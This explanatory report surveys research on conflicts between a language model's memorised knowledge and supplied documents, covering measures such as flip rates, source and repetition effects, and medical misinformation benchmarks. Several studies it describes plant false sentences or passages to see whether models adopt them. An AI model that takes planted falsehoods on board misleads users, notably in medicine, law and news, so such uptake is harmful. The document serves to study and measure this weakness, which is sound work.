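# Why knowledge conflicts in language models matter for reliability in medicine, law and news

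## What is a knowledge conflict, and why is no fixed preference safe?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on its memory and its context. Its memory, also called parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and can state without being given a document. Its context is everything it receives with the question, including retrieved documents, search results and the user's own statements. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between memory and context, between documents in the context, or within the model's memory.

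The model usually produces a single fluent answer all the same, and the user may never learn that there was a disagreement to settle.

### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers train a language model by running it over an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text a little better each time. Facts enter the parameters as a by-product. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), researchers added fictional facts to the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter raised the probability slightly, and the gain faded unless the fact was repeated. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that in small models of 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

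Memory is therefore very uneven. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and then checked the references against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size, the quality of recall followed a formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

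Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much the model read about it. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the data, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models. Because the formula uses the logarithm of S, going from 50 papers to 500 adds as much inside the bracket as going from 500,000 to 5 million. Smith and colleagues suggest that a network must store more concepts than it has separate directions for, so concepts interfere with one another, and this interference obscures rare concepts more than frequent ones. A model that fails to recall a rare fact may still produce an answer that looks just like a real one.

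A model's memory also ends at its knowledge cutoff, the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The AI company Anthropic, on its page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, defines a "reliable" cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". In September 2026, the four models on that page had cutoffs from February 2025 to June 2026, so two customers asking the same question on the same day could be using models with cutoffs sixteen months apart. Because recall depends so much on repetition, a model's knowledge of the last months before its cutoff is probably unreliable too, since few pages had discussed them yet.

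### How documents reach the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A RAG system fetches documents and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) describes a system that combines a pretrained model with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Typically, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's, and gives the model the top few. The ranking doesn't measure whether a passage is true or current.

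Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so they still contain the old fact. For this reason, in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) regard conflicts as inevitable under RAG.

Web search works similarly, except that the model first decides from the prompt whether a search is needed, according to Anthropic's documentation for its *Web search tool*. If so, software runs the search and returns the results, sometimes in several rounds, and the model writes an answer with citations. Otherwise, the model answers from memory, which may be out of date.

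A company can also write facts into the context by hand. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a May cutoff and could not have learned of this in training, so Anthropic added a notice to its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces the notice, which tells the model to confirm the events and not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic is more cautious about users' claims about recent events. In the *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), it instructs that model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after June 2026 that it cannot verify without search.

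### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort conflicts by where the two sides sit.

A language model's memory can disagree with its context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a football example in *Memory vs. Context?*. Argentina were the men's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has Argentina as champions in its memory, but a match report in its context names Spain.

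Documents can disagree with each other. A search for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage brought up pages giving 35, 37 and 38.

A model's memory can also contain contradictions, because its training text does. Suppose some web pages say a minor politician studied at one university and others name a different one. The model might give the first university when asked where the politician studied, but the second when asked which university the politician graduated from. Researchers find such contradictions by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes, according to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025).

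In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside a model trained on contradictory facts. They wrote biographies of fictional people, including 1,000 people with two biographies that differed in a single fact, such as the university. They trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on the contradictory set and another on a set without contradictions. The two copies grew confident at the same pace through most of the network's layers. The copy trained on contradictions became uncertain only from layer 40, close to the end. GPT-2 XL is an old and small model, but the three other models they tested showed the same late divergence.

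### Why sources disagree

Deciding which side of a conflict is right requires knowing its cause, not only where it occurs. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a collection of examples organized by cause. They gathered about nine Google results for each of 458 questions and had expert annotators determine whether the results disagreed and why.

In 62 cases, the pages differed because the facts had changed. For example, pages give different numbers of known exoplanets because astronomers keep finding more. The model should use the most recent information, and perhaps mention that some pages still give older figures.

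A document was simply wrong in only 5 cases. One page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and 30 May was the date of the finale. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes false evidence from outdated evidence, the previous cause, by the fact that outdated evidence was once true. A model should set false evidence aside and answer from reliable sources.

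In 115 cases the documents gave different answers that could all be correct, often because they addressed different questions. A search for when Toyota "first came" returned 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles showed that these were dates of different events in the company's history. Shared names cause the same problem, since a page about a university teacher called Jordan does not contradict one about the basketball player. The model should explain which question each answer belongs to, rather than present the answers as opposing views.

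In another 115 cases, opinions or research findings really did conflict, so an honest answer would describe the dispute. For example, some pages reported that intermittent fasting benefits people with diabetes, while others advised them against it.

The remaining 161 questions had no conflict. These proportions don't predict how often conflicts occur in any real system, because Cattan and colleagues picked questions likely to produce them. False documents were also rare partly because Google keeps poor pages out of the top ten. Five cases are too few to test much on, so *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which reuses the collection, adds a variant with planted misinformation.

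A simple rule such as "trust the newest page" works well for questions about exoplanets, but it doesn't help with *Prison Break*, and it discards correct answers about Toyota.

### Four cases

If a question has one correct answer and experts agree on it, the model's memory and the document can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
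| **Memory right** | Answer plainly. If the two appear to differ, explain which question each one answers. | Keep the memorised answer and tell the user that the document differs. |
| **Memory wrong** | Follow the document and, where it helps, mention what has changed. | Search again, or abstain: decline to answer, or pass the question to a person. |

The bottom right cell is worse than it looks because memory and document can be wrong in the same way, for instance when both come from one outdated page. They then agree, so there is no conflict to detect, and the wrong answer appears fully supported.

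The larger difficulty is that the model isn't told which cell of this table is correct. It has only the two claims and some indirect evidence, such as the document's date and publisher and the model's confidence in its memorised answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that blind faithfulness to either the document or memory is undesirable, so a designer can't safely avoid this judgement by training or instructing the model always to favour one side. They found that some proposed remedies push models to stay faithful to the context, while others push them to distrust it. The first kind is suited to cases where the world has changed and the document is right, and the second to cases where someone has planted a falsehood and memory is right.

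Fouilhé and colleagues make the same point with their football example. A model should accept the report of the 2026 final but resist false information that an attacker has inserted into its prompt. Existing models have no steady preference, and Fouilhé and colleagues could shift models' choice between context and memory by tens of percentage points by rewording the question. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) writes that the question of when context should override memory is still underexplored.

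### What a fixed preference costs

In a hypothetical collection of 100 conflicts between a model's memory and a document, the document is right in 80, memory in 15, and neither in 5. In a second such collection, the document is right in 30, memory in 65, and neither in 5. A perfect judge would pick the correct side whenever there was one, so it would be right in 95 of the 100 conflicts in each collection.

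| Errors per 100 conflicts (invented) | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 20 | 70 |
| Always follow memory | 85 | 35 |
| Perfect judge | 5 | 5 |

Following the document is the better policy for the first collection but the worse one for the second. If a team tested its system on the first and deployed it on material like the second, errors would rise from 20 to 70 even though the system had not changed.

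Even if the team knows which collection it has and picks the better rule each time, it makes 20 errors on one collection and 35 on the other, while a perfect judge makes 5 on each. Let d be the number of conflicts in which only the document is right, m the number in which only memory is right, and n the number in which neither is. Always following the document gives m + n errors, and always following memory gives d + n. A perfect judge makes n errors, so the better rule makes more by whichever of d and m is smaller. That excess disappears only if one source is never right when the other is wrong. Tossing a coin between the rules doesn't help, because the expected number of errors lies between theirs. The perfect judge can avoid its 5 errors only if it may abstain.

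So far every error has counted the same. In the first collection, leaving out the 5 conflicts where both sources are wrong, following the document makes 15 errors and following memory makes 80. If accepting a false document does six times as much harm as sticking to a false memory, the weighted totals become 90 and 80, so following memory does less harm despite making far more errors. A real system also answers many questions on which its sources agree, so its overall error rate depends on how often conflicts arise, which its operators have to measure.

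All of this is harder in medicine, law and news, where facts change. Health authorities revise guidance, legislatures amend statutes, and a morning report of an accident may be wrong by evening. In law, even the newest text can be the wrong one, because a court may have to apply the version in force when the events took place. Documents also vary in quality, and a search can return a clinical guideline next to a clinic's advertisement, or a court's judgment next to a blogger's summary of it. Mistakes in these fields can do serious harm. A patient may take the wrong dose, a client may miss a deadline, and a false report about a named person can spread well before anyone corrects it.

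## Which source do models follow, and what changes their choice?

Either a model's memory or the document it is given can be wrong, so its accuracy depends heavily on which one it follows. For some years, experiments seemed to give conflicting results. Some researchers found models that ignored the document, while others found models that repeated almost any falsehood it contained. Most of the disagreement came from how the researchers built their tests.

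### The standard experiment

Nearly all of these studies use some version of the same four steps:

1. Ask the model a question closed-book, meaning with no documents and no search, and record its answer.
2. Write or edit a document so that it supports a different answer of the same type, such as another person or another city.
3. Show the model this document together with the question, and ask again.
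4. Count how often the model repeats its first answer, how often it gives the document's answer, and how often it gives neither.

The usual score is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, define as

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute from the document. Suppose a model keeps its original answer on 20 questions out of 100, switches to the document's answer on 50, and says something else on 30. Its ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, so it can miss cases where the document confused the model without persuading it to give the substitute.

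A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may follow documents readily, or it may never have known the answer.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the model's memory was correct. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 got 49% of closed-book questions about people, films and other entities wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer from memory is the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage has the right one, Otto Preminger. Researchers who care mainly about harm therefore often report the flip rate instead, which is the share of answers that were correct without misleading context and become wrong with it.

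### Early results

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names. In a passage about the American declaration of war in April 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and changed nothing else. They skipped the closed-book step and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. The main model was T5, an early language model from Google. A version trained on general questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied on memory more than smaller ones.

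Xie and colleagues suspected that the swaps were too crude. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a passage about the capital of the USA, the passage still mentions the Washington Monument, and the rest of the text still fits the old answer. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer. For instance, when a model named Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT made up evidence for Jeff Dean. They also showed each model its own recollection as evidence and discarded the question if the model still changed its answer, because its memory wasn't firm enough to test.

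Models still tended not to follow the crude swaps, but they readily followed the coherent passages. When Xie and colleagues supplied a passage supporting the memorised answer alongside the one contradicting it, models tended to give the memorised answer.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that a model was more likely to adopt a document's value the less confident it was in its first answer and the closer the value was to the one it remembered. If a model remembers a bridge as 500 metres long, a page that wrongly gives 520 is more dangerous than one that gives 50,000, because the model is more likely to adopt the smaller error.

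### Why the early results are compatible

Training explains part of the difference. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question, and that passage didn't always contain the answer. A model often trained on passages that lack the answer may learn to rely on memory instead. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the name-swapping test on a model trained with many passages per question, and the memorization ratio fell below 3.6% on the same general questions. The model relied more on memory when the retrieved passages were less likely to contain the answer.

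The documents also affect which source a model follows, since Xie and colleagues got opposite results from crude and coherent evidence. The rest of the conversation matters too, as Jeripity Venkata (2026) shows with more recent models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. He took 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and sorted them by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In one condition, the model was given a single false sentence and then the question. In another, the conversation already included the model's own closed-book answer as an earlier reply, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In a separate run on 100 questions, he told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

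| Share of answers that follow the false sentence (%) | Sentence alone, obscure subject | Sentence alone, famous subject | After the model's own answer, obscure | After the model's own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
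| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

GPT-5.5 seems to always follow a false sentence when given only that sentence, but almost never follows the same kind of sentence when told to use its own knowledge. A researcher who tested only one of these conditions would wrongly report the result as a fixed trait of the model.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that models follow only well-written documents. Jeripity Venkata's documents were one-sentence assertions, and some were absurd. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. The three commercial models accepted nearly all of these documents when nothing else was in the context. Models may follow a document as long as it contains no clue to the original answer, but this is a guess, because he didn't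 compare crude and coherent documents himself.

### Size, familiarity and wording

The table also shows that models are less likely to abandon a famous fact than an obscure one when the prompt contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues tested how widely this holds across 31 open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion. Their prompts make a false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then ask for the correct answer. They ran 47,299 prompts about capitals and roughly 1,900 about athletes, authors, companies and official languages.

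Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Across all subjects, the rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Part of this trend arises because the smallest models had not memorised the answers. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name a single book's author even when the prompt contained no conflicting information, so on those questions they had no memorised answer to give instead of the one in the context. Capitals are a fairer test, since most of the models had memorised them.

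Of the 31 models, 17 stuck to the capital they had memorized more often for frequently mentioned countries than for rarely mentioned ones. This effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. They may have been trained on so much text that even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries are firmly stored, or the word counts used as a proxy for their training data may have matched it poorly.

The later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on how much models relied on memory. They lowered this reliance by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

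Wording mattered more than these other factors. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time when asked a plain question after the false statement, but 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Irrelevant text also had an effect. Placing about a hundred words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's acceptance of the falsehood from 29% to 93%, while similar insertions lowered acceptance by up to 39 percentage points in Ministral-3.

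Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models raw text without the usual chat format and read only the first ten tokens (words or word fragments) of each answer. This treats the models equally, but people don't normally use assistants this way, and it gives reasoning models no room to reason. The exact percentages therefore probably won't carry over to commercial products. The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in every family of newer models they tested.

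Supporting the false answer with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the context, by 1 to 57 points. It was the only change that shifted every model in the same direction.

### Named sources and repetition

Retrieved pages usually carry a publisher's name, and models respond to it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed memory from the picture by inventing everything. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They then attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts. Their measure is the change that the labels cause:

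source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. The second term includes the model's existing preference for that answer, so subtracting it leaves only the effect of the labels. Schuster and colleagues also ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

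Overall, models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. However, asking a model which source it finds more credible is an unreliable way to predict which one it will follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the reverse of the one the model showed when it answered questions.

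This ranking is roughly what a sensible person might choose, but repetition overturns it. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media account's table twice and the government's once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points in probability, even though the second copy added no new information. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts each had their own table, but only 6 points when both accounts were named above a single table, and in that case the models stayed with the government. So the models were responding to repeated text much more than to the number of sources behind it. Fouilhé and colleagues saw something similar in the Pythia models, where stating a false capital twice raised acceptance to between 85% and 97%.

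Search results often contain several copies of one text, so this weakness is easy to trigger by accident. Instructing models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

The models had no way to know which table was true. Most of them rarely chose the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered. The three OLMo-2 models gave that option a probability of about 1% or less, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59%.

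### A user and a document at once

People often state their own view when they ask a question, so a model may have to weigh its memory, the user and a document together. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. For each question they varied whether the user, a document or both asserted an answer, and whether that answer was right. They then fitted a regression:

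log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_P P + U(δ_U + β_U U′) + D(δ_D + β_D D′)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the model was right without help and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the user asserts something, D is 1 if the document does, and U′ and D′ are 1 if those assertions are correct. The odds ratio for documents, e^(δ_D + β_D), is the factor by which a correct assertion from a document multiplies the odds of a correct answer.

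For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, the factor was about 70 for its own knowledge, 11 for a document and 8 for a user. On mathematics, the order was reversed for the small Llama 3 8B, which relies on the answers it is given because it can't do the sums itself. Its factor was about 8 for its own knowledge, 50 for a document and 60 for a user.

Documents influenced answers more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. In the Llama family, this preference came from the later training stages, since the models favoured users before that training. The preference for documents nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced stock phrases with claims written to suit each question.

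More worryingly, the models were nearly as easy to mislead as to correct. Faced with a wrong assertion, they abandoned a correct answer 59% to 69% of the time on average. Given a correct assertion, they abandoned a wrong answer 78% to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the good corrections but resists fewer than half of the bad ones. Between 67% and 96% of the models fit that description, depending on the question set and the source. The "documents" were short assertions with a label, and none of the models was newer than Qwen3, so the figures describe an older generation under simple conditions.

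### What the task asks for

Following the document can be correct even when the document is false. A lawyer who asks what a contract states wants the contract's words, not the model's opinion of them. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) kept the facts constant and varied the task for GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were copying a sentence from a passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, and reporting both sides of a conflict.

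They also varied how believable the contradiction was. If a model's own answer is that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the contradicting passage might give a plausible cause, such as the gravity of Mars, or an implausible one, such as an alien dance party.

Conflict hardly affected copying, but it hurt performance on every other task. When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its memory. In both cases, the source it was told to ignore still influenced its answers. Models that grade other models' answers are affected in the same way.

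GPT-5.2 scored 33.7%, while GPT-5.5 followed only 6% of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences when told to use its own knowledge. This contrast probably has more to do with the test materials than with the difference between the models. Jeripity Venkata drew his false answers at random and warned the model that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from existing collections of realistic passages, on questions with more than one acceptable answer. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge seems to work well when the contradicting text is implausible and much less well when it is plausible.

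Repetition had mixed effects here as well. Showing a passage several times improved answers on tasks that required using it, sometimes as much as adding an explanation did. But when the model was given passages from both sides and should have reported both answers, repetition made it more one-sided. The share of its errors that gave only the contradicting side's answer rose from 23% to 48%.

### Facts that change

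People usually accept a report that a baseball player has joined a new team, because players move, but they will reject a page that gives the player a new birthplace, because a birthplace doesn't change. In principle, a model could also use whether a fact can change to decide when a document should override its memory.

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models accept a true paragraph about a fact that has changed and reject a false paragraph about a stable one. The study took from the database Wikidata 2,380 facts that changed during 2025, such as team memberships and political offices, and a similar number of stable facts, such as places of birth. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short paragraph for each fact, true or false. Seven of the eight open models tested had a knowledge cutoff before 2025.

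| Reasoning model | Gives the new, correct answer to a changed fact (%) | Gives the false answer to a stable fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2 | 94.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | 57.8 |

A model with good judgement would adopt true updates often (first column) and false claims about stable facts rarely (second column). Five of the six models adopted the false claims more often than the true updates. The second column looks worse than it is because the models didn't know all the stable facts to begin with, although Wallat and colleagues found that knowing the answer made little difference to whether a model accepted the paragraph.

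These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so Wallat and colleagues used another model to search that text for where the reasoning failed. Qwen3-8B mostly failed to detect the conflict. On stable facts, it flagged a disagreement in 17% of cases, although it had learned half of the answers. In 79% of the stable cases, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning addressed whether the fact could change, but it used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to where the models fail.

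Reminding GPT-OSS-20B about time made it more willing to accept updates but no better at recognising false ones. When the prompt gave today's date and the model's cutoff and asked it to consider whether the answer might have changed, its correct answers on changed facts rose from 51.5% to 71.6%. Its acceptance of false claims about stable facts also rose slightly, from 58.6% to 62.7%.

Augenstein describes an earlier experiment that found an even less helpful pattern. Models were hardest to persuade on facts that change regularly and easiest to persuade on facts that never change. The experiment used DynamicQA, a collection that her group built from static facts, facts that change over time, and disputed facts. The group showed models passages with altered answers and measured persuasion by how far each passage shifted the probabilities of the model's possible answers. One might expect changing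 facts to be easier to update, because the training text contains several answers to a question such as who leads a country. Memory should then be less settled, and a document should change the model's answer easily. A fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its subject's popularity did.

This matters because retrieval is used in large part to keep answers up to date. If a model follows retrieved documents about birthplaces, which don't change, but tends to rely on its memory for officeholders, it is less likely to use the documents when its memory is out of date. The system could then give old answers even with a current database.

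It is unclear how general the pattern is. The table above is consistent with it, but when Wallat and colleagues supplied false paragraphs for both kinds of fact, models accepted them at similar rates. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of change, didn't predict resistance at all. However, most of his questions were about facts such as a film's director, which don't change no matter how often people edit the entry.

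### Inside the network

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a network that settle a conflict. Much of this work studies attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another as the model works out the next token. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin and others identified in 2024 some heads that specialise in memory and others that specialise in context, and proposed switching off the ones that cause conflicts. However, Fouilhé and colleagues report a finding by Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong (2025) that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably push the model towards either source. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also points out that researchers can predict a model's choice from its internal signals, and can change the choice by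 altering them, but neither result proves that the unaltered model uses those signals to choose.

### Artificial documents and real ones

Almost all the evidence above comes from conflicts that researchers constructed, because a controlled test needs two documents that differ in only one respect. A model's answer to a false sentence about Poland is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle ten long web pages. Medical benchmarks, which use the same design with clinical questions, have the same limitation. Evidence on commercial models is also limited, because the results on named sources, changing facts and wording all come from open models, many of them small.

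Augenstein's group tested models on DRUID, a collection of claims paired with real documents for verifying them. The retrieved documents rarely contradicted the models' memory outright, and models rejected real documents less often than artificial tests had suggested. The earliest studies therefore probably exaggerated how often models favor memory over documents, at least in ordinary retrieval.

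Other features of the text mattered more. Models made more use of fact-checkers' pages, perhaps because these are assertive and direct, and of documents that closely resembled the question. Their answers were less faithful to long documents. References to outside sources had little to do with whether a model used a document, though a careful reader might take them as a sign of quality. No single feature was enough to predict when a model would fail to use what it had retrieved.

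## What happens in medicine when the supplied evidence is wrong or contradictory?

Language models often receive evidence along with a health question. A patient pastes in a web page, a clinic's software adds a discharge note, or a search tool fetches research abstracts. Any of these can be wrong, so researchers have repeated the standard conflict experiment with medical material, from ordinary web pages to trial reports in which a toaster replaces the drug.

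### A right page and a wrong page

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses real web pages rather than false ones written by a language model. The pages come from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a research competition on health searches. Its organisers supplied questions such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?", a correct answer to each based on scientific evidence, and pages that assessors had marked as answering yes or no. Zhang and colleagues paired pages that gave the right answer with pages that gave the wrong one, making 920 pairs on 81 questions. The pages average 2,347 words, so the test is much closer to a real search than one that uses single-sentence falsehoods.

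Each model answered yes or no under five conditions: with no page, with only the correct page, with only the incorrect page, and with both pages in each of the two possible orders.

| Correct answers (%) | Closed-book | Right page | Wrong page | Both, right page first | Both, wrong page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
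| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |

The score of GPT-4o, now an old model, rose 20 percentage points when it was given a correct page and fell 13 when it was given an incorrect one. When it was given the same two pages together, its score depended heavily on which came first. These results don't support a general rule for ordering documents, because order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the correct page last.

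The closed-book accuracy scores are flattering because the correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs. A program that always answered "no" would come within four points of GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also report macro F1, which scores the "yes" and "no" answers separately and averages the two. On that measure GPT-4o gets 76 and that program would get about 42, so GPT-4o's answers do reflect considerable knowledge of these questions.

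Llama and Qwen did worse with the right page than with no page. The length of the context may be part of the reason, since Llama did best when it was short.

Meditron3-8B, a version of the same Llama model with further training on medical text, made both kinds of error less often. When its closed-book answer was wrong, it kept that answer despite being given the right page 38.3% of the time, against 66.5% for Llama. When its closed-book answer was right, it switched to the wrong page's answer 31.9% of the time, against 58.7% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by keeping a wrong answer from memory than by accepting a wrong page. Meditron3-8B's rates fit that conclusion, but its closed-book answers were right far more often than wrong, so it made the second error more often overall. It switched from right to wrong on 23.5% of all 920 pairs and kept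 a wrong answer on about 7%.

Every prompt that included a page told the model to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that repeated the answer from an incorrect page was following the prompt, so the low scores in the third column reflect instruction-following as well as a tendency to accept false information.

### One false sentence

A single false sentence can mislead a model more than a whole page can. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing collections. Most are exam questions, and some are about the stages of a patient's care. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true sentence supporting the correct option and a false sentence supporting each of the others, producing 48,889 false sentences in all.

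Zhou and colleagues tested 11 configurations, counting some models twice because they ran them with more and less reasoning. Each model answered the question first with no added sentences, then with one false sentence, and then with the full set of sentences, including the true one.

Supplying one false sentence reduced the models' mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right, a measure called the flip rate. In most of these cases they switched to the option that the false sentence supported, which suggests that they were following its claim rather than making random errors.

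When models were given a sentence supporting every option, the flip rate was only 18.7%. Since each option then has one claim in its favour, the model has to choose by some other means, such as its memory. Xie and colleagues found much the same on general questions when they gave models evidence for both sides. With a sentence for every option, mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text, because the true sentence corrected some wrong answers while the false ones changed some right answers to wrong ones.

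| | Correct, question alone (%) | Flip rate, one false sentence (%) | Stated as fact | From the patient | From an authority | Flip rate, a claim for every option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5 | 65.0 | 84.6 | 13.9 | 94.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3 | 36.1 | 55.1 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 75.6 | 39.9 | 58.2 | 12.1 | 49.6 | 6.1 |
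| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 38.0 | 80.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 65.1 | 74.1 | 43.3 | 77.3 | 41.1 |
| Mean of all 11 | 71.1 | 51.5 | 65.2 | 18.5 | 69.5 | 18.7 |

The three middle columns divide the single false sentences by their apparent source. The sentences were bare statements of fact, reports of what a patient believed, or claims that cited an authority such as a guideline, a discharge note, a hospital protocol or a senior doctor.

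Citing an authority raised the mean flip rate by only about four points over a bare statement, and it lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude in the configurations shown. Attributing the claim to the patient cut the mean flip rate by 47 points. Models can therefore accept a false medical claim without a cited guideline, but they seem to discount claims attributed to a patient. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favor institutions over individuals. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the three framings among the same questions in a smaller test of three models, and patient claims were still by far the least likely to change a model's answer.

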